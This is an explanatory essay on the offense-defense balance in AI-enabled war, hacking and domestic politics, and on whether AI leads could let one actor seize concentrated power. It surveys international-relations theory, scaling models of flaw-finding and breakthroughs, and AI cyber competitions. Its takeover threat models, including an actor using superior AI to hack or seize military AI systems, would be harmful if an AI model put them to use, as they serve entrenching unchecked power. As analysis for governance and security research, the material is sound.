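# The offense-defense balance in AI-enabled military, cyber and persuasion capabilities, and its effect on concentrated power

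## What the offense-defense balance is and how it bears on concentrated power

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend, relative to a defender, to achieve a given level of success with a given kind of attack. The idea comes from the study of war between states, where scholars have used it since the 1970s to explain why conquest and arms races happen more easily in some periods than in others. Writers on artificial intelligence have adopted it because AI may change the costs of attack and defense by different amounts in hacking, warfare and domestic politics.

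One worry about advanced AI is that a government or company with far stronger AI than anyone else's could disable everyone able to stop it. Mitre (2025), a vice president at the research organization RAND, raised a version of this worry with a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. He asked the senators to imagine a company whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% in the field. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, might give whoever has it first a "decisive wonder weapon."

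Power concentration, the feared result, means a small group of people holding largely unchecked power over everyone else. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, calls it "extreme" only when AI lets a few actors acquire this power, they use it to disempower most people, and their position becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest it. An advantage to aggressors is only one of the routes the paper lists. A developer could also sell its systems to everybody and keep nearly all of the profit, without attacking anyone. The offense-defense balance matters when somebody resists and the would-be ruler has to overcome them.

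### A ratio of costs

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the classic definition of the offense-defense balance. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and defense has the advantage when the reverse is true. Jervis then split the idea into two questions. The first is how many dollars a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether it is better to strike or to wait, given the forces both sides already have.

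Twenty years later Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, quote an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, in which a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million in defense, so the balance is 3:1. At 10:1, only a very rich state can afford conquest. At 1:2, an attacker needs to spend only half of what the defender spent, so any state with a hostile neighbor is in danger.

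The example assumes that an attacker who spends enough is certain to win, and that if $3 million beats $1 million, then $6 million beats $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop both assumptions by using a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success based on how much each side invests.

Conditions are offense-dominant when attack is cheaper than defense against it, and defense-dominant when defense is cheaper. Some authors use the terms more loosely. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, holds that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls a period offense-dominant when conquest is easier than usual. A writer who says that a new technology "favors the offense" may likewise mean only that attack has become cheaper than it was, which can be true even if defense is still cheaper than attack.

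### Leads, first moves and first strikes

The offense-defense balance is different from a capability lead or a first-mover advantage, though they are easily confused. A capability lead is how far one actor's best AI is ahead of its rivals' best, in time or performance. A first-mover advantage is what an actor gains by obtaining or using a capability before its rivals do, such as a head start on the next system or a period when no rival has the weapon.

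First-strike advantage, the subject of Jervis's second question, is a separate concept. It is what a side gains by attacking first once both sides are armed. If two air forces park their bombers in rows on open airfields, each has a strong reason to bomb the other first. Yet a modest sum spent on concrete shelters might stop such a raid. In that case the balance of costs favors defense, but the incentive to strike first remains until the shelters are built.

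How much power a lead in AI gives its holder depends on the offense-defense balance, as a rough calculation shows. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an assessment by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, no country today earns more than a quarter of world output. If a country with exactly a quarter fought all the others together, and everyone spent the same share of income, it would have one dollar for every three of theirs. If an attacker must spend three dollars to overcome each dollar of defense (a 3:1 balance), the country would need nine dollars to win, so its AI would have to make each dollar as effective as nine. At 1:1, a threefold advantage would be enough, and if attack cost only a third as much as defense, the country would need no lead at all.

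This arithmetic is crude, partly because the other countries may not act together and money does not decide every war. But a country whose AI made its forces five times as effective, an enormous lead, would defeat all the others combined if attackers needed a 1:1 force ratio to win, and would fail if they needed 3:1.

Nuclear weapons may be the clearest real case in which a state cannot turn a lead into victory. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. The weaker side does not have to match the stronger side's army if it can inflict more damage than victory is worth.

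### The security dilemma and preventive war

Much of the interest in the balance comes from its effect on states that would rather be left alone. The security dilemma, in Jervis's account, is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A household can put bars on its windows without alarming the neighbors, but Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw it as a weapon aimed at them, and the two countries could frighten each other this way even if neither government wanted war.

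The security dilemma is milder when defense is cheaper than attack. A state can then answer its rival's buildup with a smaller one, the rival can respond with a smaller one still, and the arms race settles down. When attack is cheaper, waiting is dangerous, and even a state that only wants security may have to act like an aggressor.

Jervis thought it also mattered whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, which looks hard to do with AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply entangled and often functionally identical. A government that sees a rival build a new data center has little way of knowing whether it will be used for drug research or a weapons program.

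Van Evera lists ten ways in which offense dominance makes war more likely. The most relevant to a race for AI is preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. He argues that small changes in strength matter more when conquest is easy. Suppose the ratio of forces between two states shifts from 2 to 1 in one side's favor to 2 to 1 against it. If an attacker needs a 3 to 1 advantage to conquer, neither state can conquer the other before or after the change. If an attacker needs only 1.5 to 1, the state that could have conquered its neighbor can now be conquered by it. Van Evera uses these figures to explain why a surprise attack is worthwhile when conquest is easy, but the same arithmetic applies to slow decline. When conquest is easy, a declining state has a reason to fight while it can still win, and war also looks feasible. Strong defenses weaken that reason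 because the state could stay safe even if its rival pulled ahead.

The argument also applies to AI if a widening capability lead replaces a growing army. It requires only a belief that attack is easy. Van Evera holds that perceived offense dominance creates the same dangers as real offense dominance, and thinks people have imagined it more often than it has existed. Jervis recounts that before 1914, both sides believed whoever moved first on land could disrupt the other's mobilization and gain an insurmountable advantage. At sea, where everyone knew what mines, submarines and coastal forts could do, each navy prepared to defend itself.

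Karl Mueller makes the corresponding point about AGI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Fear that a rival is about to achieve a disarming first strike could provoke an attack, even if such a strike is technically impossible. There is a little evidence on how such beliefs relate to policy preferences. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on exercises in which participants advised the US government on its response to an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. Exercises of this kind cannot show whether the belief made participants more aggressive or whether aggressive people are more inclined to hold it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger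 of an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. They advise the United States to make itself hard to hurt, regardless of who develops AGI first.

Scholars disagree about whether easy conquest leads to war. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, argued that offense dominance might make leaders more careful, because any war would then carry a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few policymakers in history have reasoned that way. He tests his own theory with three case studies (Europe since 1789, ancient China, and the United States since 1789), which are thin support for a general law. The dispute matters less for concentrated power than for peace, because even if wars were rare, a single successful one would be enough to concentrate power.

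### Whether the concept is too vague

In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy reviewed the literature on the offense-defense balance and concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful. Writers had used it to mean the ease of taking territory, the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs, and the incentive to strike first. These measures can disagree. For example, bombers that are vulnerable on their airfields create an incentive to strike first, even when territory is hard to take.

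The concept is also vague in writing on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the balance as "the relative advantage between attackers and defenders", without specifying what the advantage is in. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that "offense-defense balance" can refer to vulnerability, coercion, difficulty or the extent of damage.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give the best reply. They say that a balance exists only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so it is often better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than of "the" balance. Cogan and Panda give an example in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*. Using criteria drawn from Glaser and Kaufmann, they conclude that drones can help Taiwan defend itself against China, provided that Taiwan buys them cost-effectively, keeps production going under pressure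 and adapts its doctrine. Defining the balance this narrowly keeps the concept useful, because one can check such specific claims, but it rules out the sweeping claim that AI favors attackers or defenders.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* proposes asking how AI shifts the balance instead of which side has the advantage. That is useful for deciding which tools to build, but judging the risk of a takeover also requires knowing how large the advantage is. World conquest may remain far out of reach if the advantage attackers need falls from 10:1 to 5:1, but it might not if that advantage falls from 2:1 to 1:1.

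*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats society as a single party in order to study the effects of releasing a model to the world. That approach doesn't help in studying concentrated power, where the attacker and the defender may both belong to the same society.

### Three contests

Three groups could stop an actor with the strongest AI: other states, the institutions and armed forces of the actor's own state, and the population. The actor's confrontation with each group has its own offense-defense balance.

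In a contest between states, the attacker wants to conquer, disarm or coerce a rival. When a small group moves against its own state, the attackers, who may be officers, officials or company executives, want control of existing institutions. 80,000 Hours mentions hacking as one means, since a group far ahead in cyber offense might disable many military AI systems at once or take them over. When a government moves against its citizens, it attacks their ability to talk privately, organize and refuse, and the citizens defend that ability. If the citizens try to remove the ruler, they become the attackers.

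Winning one contest does not mean winning the others. 80,000 Hours points out that no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, so a group that had seized one institution would still be far from controlling all of those decisions.

The same technology can also be defensive in one contest and offensive in another. Software that reads every message sent in a country and picks out suspicious ones defends the state against foreign spies and officers planning a coup, but it is also a weapon against citizens who want to organize a protest. Similarly, Taiwan might use armed drones to make an invasion harder. But a few people could control a drone force without thousands of soldiers willing to follow orders, so a country that buys drones for defense could make its own government easier to seize.

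One of two opposed expectations about AI and power is that AI will make attack easier, so whoever has the best AI first can overcome everyone else before they catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI is often offense-dominant, because an engineered pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure, and an attacker on critical infrastructure needs only one overlooked flaw while the defender has to deal with them all. These are reasons to expect damage, but damage alone doesn't give an attacker control of a territory. And if many people can obtain such weapons, weak actors can attack as well as strong ones, which is why Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, worries more about the spread of weapons of mass destruction than about a single conqueror. Easy attack concentrates power when few actors have the means and when success lets the winner rule.

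The other expectation is that AI will make defense easy, so that many independent powers survive even if one of them is well ahead. In support, Jervis notes that fortifications in some periods were a "great equalizer" that let small states hold off large ones, whereas in periods of easy conquest, rulers destroyed the feudal barons and centralized power. But a baron's castle protected him from his peasants as well as from the king. Easy defense between states does not determine the balance between rulers and the people they rule. If rulers can also defend themselves easily at home, a world of many secure states could consist largely of governments that their own people cannot remove.

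## How the balance shifts as both sides' capabilities grow

A balance of 3:1 may change just because both sides have more to spend. If two neighboring countries each double their armies, an invasion can become easier or harder even though neither country has gained on the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that growth on both sides often helps attackers at first and defenders later. Their result matters for AI because AI can multiply things both sides already have, such as drones or hours spent looking for software flaws.

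### Two measures of the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe write the contest success function as E[S] = F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the attacker's expected success. Analysts can choose a measure of success, S, that suits the conflict, such as square miles captured, or 1 for victory and 0 for defeat. They can measure investment in dollars or in armored divisions.

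The function yields two measures of the balance. *Ratio-for-success* sets a target, S\*, and divides the defender's investment by the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect to reach it:

R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S\*}

The ratio divides the defender's spending by the attacker's, so a higher number means an easier attack, and the 3:1 balance in Lynn-Jones's example becomes 1/3. *Success-from-a-ratio* instead fixes the ratio of the two investments and gives the attacker's expected success. If the defender invests R\* times as much as the attacker, that success is F(D/R\*, D).

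Both measures depend on D, so the balance can move while the ratio of spending stays the same. A country that walls off its whole border gets far more than twice the protection of a country that walls off half, since an invader will go around the half-wall. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

### Searching for software flaws

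A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows of and the defender does not. Suppose a system contains N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them on average until none remain. The attacker then finds min(N, A) flaws, meaning A of them or all N, whichever is smaller. The defender misses a share of the flaws equal to (N − min(N, D))/N. If the two sides search independently, the expected number of zero-days is the product:

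E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Defender's effort | Zero-days if the attacker's effort is the same | Zero-days if the attacker's effort is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides make little effort, they rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker can use almost everything it finds. As both increase their effort equally, the number of zero-days rises to 2.5 at an effort of 5 each, then falls because the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs an effort of about 1.1 if the defender's is 1, only 2 if it is 5, and 10 if it is 9. If the defender's effort exceeds 9, no amount of effort by the attacker is enough.

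The right-hand column shows how much a capability lead helps the attacker. An attacker who can find all ten flaws has nine zero-days against a defender who has barely started, five against one who is halfway through, and none against one who has finished. In the last case, even AI a hundred times better would not help the attacker, because there are no flaws left to find.

The model tracks the average number of zero-days, but a determined attacker may need only one. If each side finds five of the ten flaws, the attacker has at least one zero-day more than 99% of the time. If each side finds nine, there is still a 90% chance that the attacker has found the one flaw the defender missed. The chance of a break-in therefore barely falls until the defender finds the last flaw, and a defender who has nearly finished is much less safe than the falling average suggests.

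### Breaking through a defended line

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion follows the same pattern. An attacker can strike at any of N points along a front. The defender does not know which, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker masses its own at a few points. Congestion and artillery fire limit the number of troops either side can usefully place at one point to M. To break through, the attacker needs more than B times the defender's strength at that point (the traditional rule of thumb puts B at three). S is the size of the force that gets past the line.

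Suppose there are ten points, a limit of 1 unit per point and a breakthrough ratio of 2. If each side has 1 unit, the defender has 0.1 at every point. The attacker puts its whole unit at one point, loses 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 of it, and gets 0.8 through. With 2 units each, the attacker loses 0.4 at each of two points and gets 1.2 through. With 4 units each, it loses 0.8 at each of four points and again gets 0.8 through. With 5 units each, the defender has 0.5 at every point, which is enough to stop the 1 unit an attacker can put there, so nothing gets through even if the attacking army is larger.

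The Normandy landings of 1944 show both effects. A long Allied disinformation campaign forced Germany to spread its troops over many possible landing sites. Even so, the Allies came close to the limit on how many troops they could concentrate in one place, and Sword Beach became congested. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that much larger forces on both sides could have let Germany defend every site it thought plausible, while much smaller ones could have left the Allies with too few men ashore to achieve anything. Stephen Biddle and colleagues' far more detailed 1991 model of ground combat also predicts that growth helps the attacker first and the defender later.

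### When to expect the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They treat an attack as a contest over many possible openings, each of which the two sides can cover to some degree, and they name four conditions that together produce the pattern:

- Local defense superiority: the attacker gains almost nothing at an opening that the defender covers fully.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every opening fully.
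- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find an opening that it covers much better than the defender does.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at one opening, and almost nothing if it fails at every one.

A warship that defends itself with interceptor missiles probably cannot reach saturation. Suppose each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship. If the ship fires D interceptors at A missiles, the expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). With P = 0.9, Q = 1 and one interceptor per missile, the expected number of hits rises from one to ten as the attack grows from 10 missiles to 100. It keeps rising without limit if both sides continue to grow in proportion. A solid wall of interceptors would change that, but interceptors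 packed so closely would interfere with and destroy one another, and a ship can carry only a limited number.

Defensive drones might do better, because they could hover around a target, coordinate their movements and take on one intruder after another. A large enough swarm might so be able to close off the airspace. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is plausible but far from certain. The possibility also matters less if guns or other weapons turn out to be the main defense against drones.

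All of this concerns growth in quantity. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) borrow Samuel Huntington's distinction between inventing a weapon, such as the dreadnought battleship, and building more of it, as Britain and Germany did in the race that followed. They argue that growth in numbers is easier to forecast, because new weapons call for new tactics, which armies learn by trial and error. Before 1914, most analysts failed to see how machine guns and barbed wire had already changed the balance. AI will surely bring inventions too, and an invention can change the function F itself, so that calculations based on the old function no longer apply.

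### Whether the software model's assumptions hold

The model makes three doubtful assumptions: that attacker and defender search independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that a flaw stops being dangerous once the defender finds it.

If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that such correlation favors the defender. In the extreme case, where both sides find flaws in the same order, equal efforts would leave the attacker with no zero-days, however large those efforts were. The attacker would gain zero-days only by searching further than the defender. An attacker effort of 7 against a defender effort of 5 would leave two, compared with 3.5 if the two sides searched independently. Defenders would then have good reason to want the same tools as the strongest attacker.

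In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla argued that when a defender finds a flaw, attackers probably don't have it and may never find it. He used a US government database of flaws as it stood in May 2003. If searchers were using up the supply of flaws, discoveries in any one version of a program should become rarer as it aged. He found no clear decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. Even when he pooled 1,391 flaws in a way that exaggerated any decline, it took about two and a half years for half of them to be found. He could not rule out that searching did not reduce the supply at all.

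The software model gives a similar result when the number of flaws, N, is very large. With 10,000 flaws, raising both sides' efforts from 10 to 100 raises the number of zero-days from about 10 to 99. Further increases begin to favor the defender, by reducing the number of zero-days, only once both efforts reach 5,000.

Thor Lancelot Simon disputed Rescorla's claim at the time on a cryptography mailing list, saying that in his experience people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that the extent of independent rediscovery was "certainly an open question". A later message from Simon (2004) quotes Rescorla asking why, if people do find the same bugs, obvious errors survive for so long in popular code. Rescorla's data cannot settle the dispute because he had no measure of how hard people were searching. The rate of discovery might have held steady only because people searched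 harder as fewer bugs remained. His figures, which are also more than twenty years old, suggest that defenders were then a long way from saturation, but they do not show whether AI can get them there.

New flaws are a harder problem for defenders. Suppose AI lets both sides find ten times as many flaws, but also lets companies write ten times as much code with the same number of flaws per line. If each side used to find 5 of 10 flaws independently, the attacker had on average 2.5 zero-days, meaning flaws the defender had missed. Now each side finds 50 of 100, and the attacker has 25. The defender still finds only half the flaws, while the number of zero-days has grown tenfold. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defenders to win in the long run only if they can find large majorities of their flaws and outpace the arrival of new ones. They cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks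 it will eventually be feasible to find and fix every flaw in a given piece of software.

Fixing flaws also takes time. Rescorla notes that many machines remain vulnerable months after a fix comes out, and attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement. Until their owners install the fix, those machines are easier to attack than they were before the defender found the flaw.

### Whether technology moves the balance at all

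Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that growing capabilities will shift the balance much. He points out that the cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet no country has gained a decisive advantage in hacking. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude with no noticeable change in biological attacks. War deaths per capita varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to airstrikes. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because every attacker is also a defender. Conquerors have to hold what they conquer and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier does not necessarily change who is strong. He thinks the burden of proof lies with those who expect AI to be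 different.

Ben Stewart gave counterexamples in a comment on Tabarrok's essay. Castles favored defenders until cannon made them obsolete, and machine guns and barbed wire favored defenders again in the First World War. A 2021 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, also describes the balance as constantly shifting. Stewart accepted that changes in the balance may not drive how often or how fiercely states fight, and Tabarrok's graph of war deaths can support little more than that.

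O'Keefe (2024) argues in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that deaths are a poor measure of the offense-defense balance because strong defenses can raise the death toll by prolonging a war, as they did after 1914. He would look at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, and he is 99% confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1%. That trend fits a history of successful conquest, though better transport and administration could also have produced it.

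O'Keefe also observes that a stable long-run average does not help a people destroyed during a brief period of easy conquest, because they do not come back when defenses improve. I think this reply matters most for concentrated power, or at least it is the one that cannot be rebutted with Tabarrok's data. It also fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. An attacker who is far enough ahead could strike while growth still favors offense and then prevent everyone else from reaching the levels at which defense wins.

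Other commenters questioned the idea that every attacker is also a defender. Wei Dai noted that someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease has nothing to defend. A would-be ruler has to live in the world afterwards and stop rivals from copying his weapons, so Tabarrok's explanation applies better to him than to a terrorist. gwern added that the historical record is no guide to the danger of weapons that nobody has used, such as nuclear bombs designed to leave lasting radioactivity.

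Equal progress on both sides does not necessarily cancel out. Another commenter, finm, suggested that if some step in defense takes a fixed time, perhaps because a person has to respond, faster technology on both sides favors attack. Marcel D described a simple simulation in which multiplying both sides' budgets helped attackers when there was far more code than anyone could search, though he warned that the simulation might contain bugs.

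### Why the middle may be worst

If the balance does move, it seems natural to assume that every step toward offense makes states worse off. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, dispute this. They model two identical states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. If the attacker has arms a and the defender has arms d, the attacker wins with probability

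m × a / (m × a + d)

The number m represents the offense-defense balance. At m = 1, equal forces have equal chances. At m = 1/3, the attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance, and at m = 3 the defender needs three times the attacker's. Doubling both a and d leaves each side's chances unchanged, so offensive-then-defensive scaling cannot occur in this model. Bressler and colleagues set m from outside the model and examine how changing it affects welfare, meaning the total value both states can expect to enjoy now and in the future.

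Welfare is U-shaped in m. When m is very low, attack is nearly hopeless, so small armies are enough to deter it and both states do well. As m rises, each state needs more arms to deter the other, which leaves it less to consume. Eventually neither can afford enough arms to deter an attack, and they fight.

Wars are most demanding near m = 1, because that is where extra arms make the most difference. Starting from equal forces, 1% more arms adds about 0.25 percentage points to a side's chance of winning at m = 1. At m = 9 it adds only 0.09, since being the attacker matters so much more, and states spend less on the war. Wars are also shorter when offense is strong. The model divides a war into operations, each with a probability of 1/(m + 1) of ending in stalemate and leading to another. On average a war then takes four operations at m = 1/3, two at m = 1 and 1.1 at m = 9. (The paper's combined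 formula for the cost of war has the fraction upside down. These figures follow from the two equations behind it.)

A state that has conquered all its rivals no longer needs an army. Bressler and colleagues cite Japan, where siege cannon and permanent armies helped three successive warlords end more than a century of civil war by 1600, and China, where new siege engines helped the state of Qin conquer its rivals in nine years. They rank strong defense as best, strong offense as second best, and a balance between the two as worst. If growth in AI helped attackers first and defenders later, states that began with strong defenses might pass through that balance twice, unless one state conquered the others in the meantime.

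Nuclear weapons may prevent that, since in the model, as Fearon also argues, attacking is not worthwhile when even a victorious attacker would lose more than it gained. Bressler and colleagues warn, as Van Evera does, that leaders often overestimate offense, and they do not claim that uniting the world by conquest would be an improvement.

Bressler and colleagues' ranking is a poor guide to concentrated power. Strong offense ranks second because one state eliminates the other and can then stop paying for arms. The model treats each state as a single actor, so how the winner governs does not affect the result. Bressler and colleagues acknowledge that consolidation can entrench a bad regime, but their model leaves that cost out.

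## Finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws

In computer security, attackers and defenders both search programs for flaws, and both can use the same AI model to do it. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggests that AI may have some of its largest and earliest effects in this field, because hacking is entirely digital and developers can train models on it directly. A side with much better AI than its opponent would have an obvious advantage, but it is harder to say who gains when both sides have the same AI.

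### The stages of an attack and a defense

An attack has roughly four stages: reconnaissance, entry, movement and effect. In reconnaissance, attackers gather information about possible targets, and AI lets them study thousands of organizations at once and pick the weakest. Defenders can survey their own networks with the same tools, but this helps only if someone fixes the problems they find.

The attacker next needs a way in, such as an unrepaired flaw or a stolen password. AI helps both sides find flaws, and the zero-day formula suggests that equal progress helps attackers at first and defenders later. But attackers often don't need a new flaw. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, none of which exploited a new weakness.

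Once inside a network, the attacker moves from machine to machine, collecting passwords and privileges until it reaches something valuable. Skilled people can spend days or weeks on this, so AI saves attackers a lot of labor. But moving around gives defenders a good chance to catch the attacker, which has to explore a network that the defender already knows and can watch. AI that reads every log entry would help the defender further, provided that a person or an automated system can respond as fast as an AI attacker moves.

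The last stage is the effect, which may be copying secrets, destroying data or switching off machinery. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing their goals. How much harm they can do depends largely on how the target is built. CSET, a Georgetown research center, warns that AI systems could concentrate too much information or control in one place, and that organizations without manual controls may cope less well with an attack.

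Defense starts with the design of software and networks. AI makes secure design harder by adding code and complexity, though it could also reduce the number of network connections defenders have to monitor. Defenders then look for the remaining flaws. A software maker has an advantage over outsiders because it can search its own code before releasing it. Repairing a flaw is more delicate than finding it because the repair, or patch, must not break anything else. Users then have to install the patch.

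Detecting intruders has depended on automation for decades. Withers (2025) recounts in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that defenders first programmed computers to recognize known malicious software. By 2018, up to 94% of malicious programs could change their own code to avoid being recognized, and defenders had come to rely on machine learning. Defenders also have to remove intruders and restore what they damaged, and an organization that does this quickly can survive many break-ins.

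To break into a system, an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must stop every attempt. Once inside, the attacker has to complete every remaining step, and the defender needs to stop only one of them.

### Eighteen arguments

Lohn collected the arguments that scholars have made about who has the advantage in cyber conflict and asked how AI would change each one. He found nine on each side (the rows below are not pairs):

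| Arguments for defense | Arguments for offense |
|---|---|
| Defenders shape the networks on which the conflict takes place | Attackers need only one success |
| Defenders can make their systems resilient | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| Defenders can observe their own networks | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders can provide resources locally | Attackers choose their goals |
| Attackers must penetrate every defense | Targets are easy to find |
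| Defenders outnumber attackers | Defense has to be reliable |
| Attacks take time | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Attacks risk escalation | Defenders have weaknesses that recur from one system to the next |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Defenders depend on shared systems that have weaknesses of their own |

He considered five levels of AI: today's systems, systems that work reliably and independently, systems with expert skill, systems that reach hard limits, and systems that break those limits. He also examined 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog had collected. He listed 44 ways AI might affect cyber conflict.

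Some of these effects help attackers and others help defenders. Faster AI weakens the argument that attacks take time, for example, but AI that can monitor a whole network strengthens the argument that defenders can observe their own systems. Lohn concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders, because they have too many different goals. He does see a way for defenders to gain more from AI than attackers do. According to CSET, they could do this by using their ability to delay and obstruct attackers, if AI can reliably do the work that now overwhelms defenders and they keep up with newly discovered flaws, though that outcome is far from guaranteed.

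A cost ratio would be hard to calculate in any case. Lohn notes that in earlier work he found estimates of the cost of offensive operations that differed by six orders of magnitude.

His list is more useful when the question is about one attacker with one goal. The freedom to choose a target helps a criminal gang a great deal, because it can give up on a well-defended bank and rob another. It helps a state that wants to disable its main rival much less, because the state has to attack the rival's military command however well defended that is. A state that wants to steal a secret is somewhere in between, since it can try any machine that holds a copy.

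### How AI could come to favor attackers

Withers thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, because it lets defenders watch large networks and respond quickly. He gives three reasons this could change.

The most powerful AI is becoming expensive to run, which favors wealthy attackers with a specific target. Older automated tools needed little computation, whereas the newest models often do better the longer they work on a problem. Suppose a thorough search of one program costs $10,000. A company with 1,000 programs would pay $10 million to search them all, but an attacker could spend $10,000 on the one program it cared about. If a rich attacker spent $1 million on that program, the company would need $1 billion to match this effort across all its programs.

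Defenders can reduce this disadvantage by sharing the work of finding flaws. If a million organizations use the same operating system, one search by its maker can protect all of them. This is harder for software that only one organization uses, such as the software in some weapons and factories.

Withers also expects AI to automate whole attacks. Sophisticated attacks have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, which makes them hard to coordinate with a military campaign. He sees this as one lesson of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, in which cyberattacks played a modest role although many experts had predicted a decisive one. An AI that prepared such attacks in hours could help an invading army much more, and would leave people less time to prevent escalation.

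His remaining reason is that AI is unreliable, and attackers can tolerate mistakes more easily than defenders. An attacker may not care if its AI crashes a server it was trying to enter. But if a hospital's defensive AI shuts down the patient records, it causes the kind of harm the hospital wanted to prevent.

### Measuring discovery and repair

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge between 2023 and 2025 to develop AI that finds and repairs software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the results, calls it the largest competition of its kind. For the final, the organizers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code based on real open-source software. DARPA reports that the teams' systems found 54 of the flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61% of all 70). They therefore patched about 80% of the flaws they found. These figures combine the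 results of seven teams, so the best single system may have done less well.

The work was fast and fairly cheap. Patching took 45 minutes on average, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports a cost of about $152 for each successful task, such as proving that a flaw exists or writing a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each distinct flaw patched, counting both planted and real flaws, though they duplicated much of one another's work.

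The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. Much of the world's most basic software is written in C, including the core of the Linux operating system, so this was a serious gap in 2025, though it has probably narrowed since. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the Linux project patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, and that AI was speeding up both discovery and repair. Nobody knows how many flaws remain, so the number of patches does not show how close defenders are to finding them all.

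DARPA's contest had no attackers. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, instead had AI systems fight each other in 23 matches. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other. Every team ran one attacking agent and one defending agent, both based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The 23 matches therefore produced 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defense:

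| Result | Number out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
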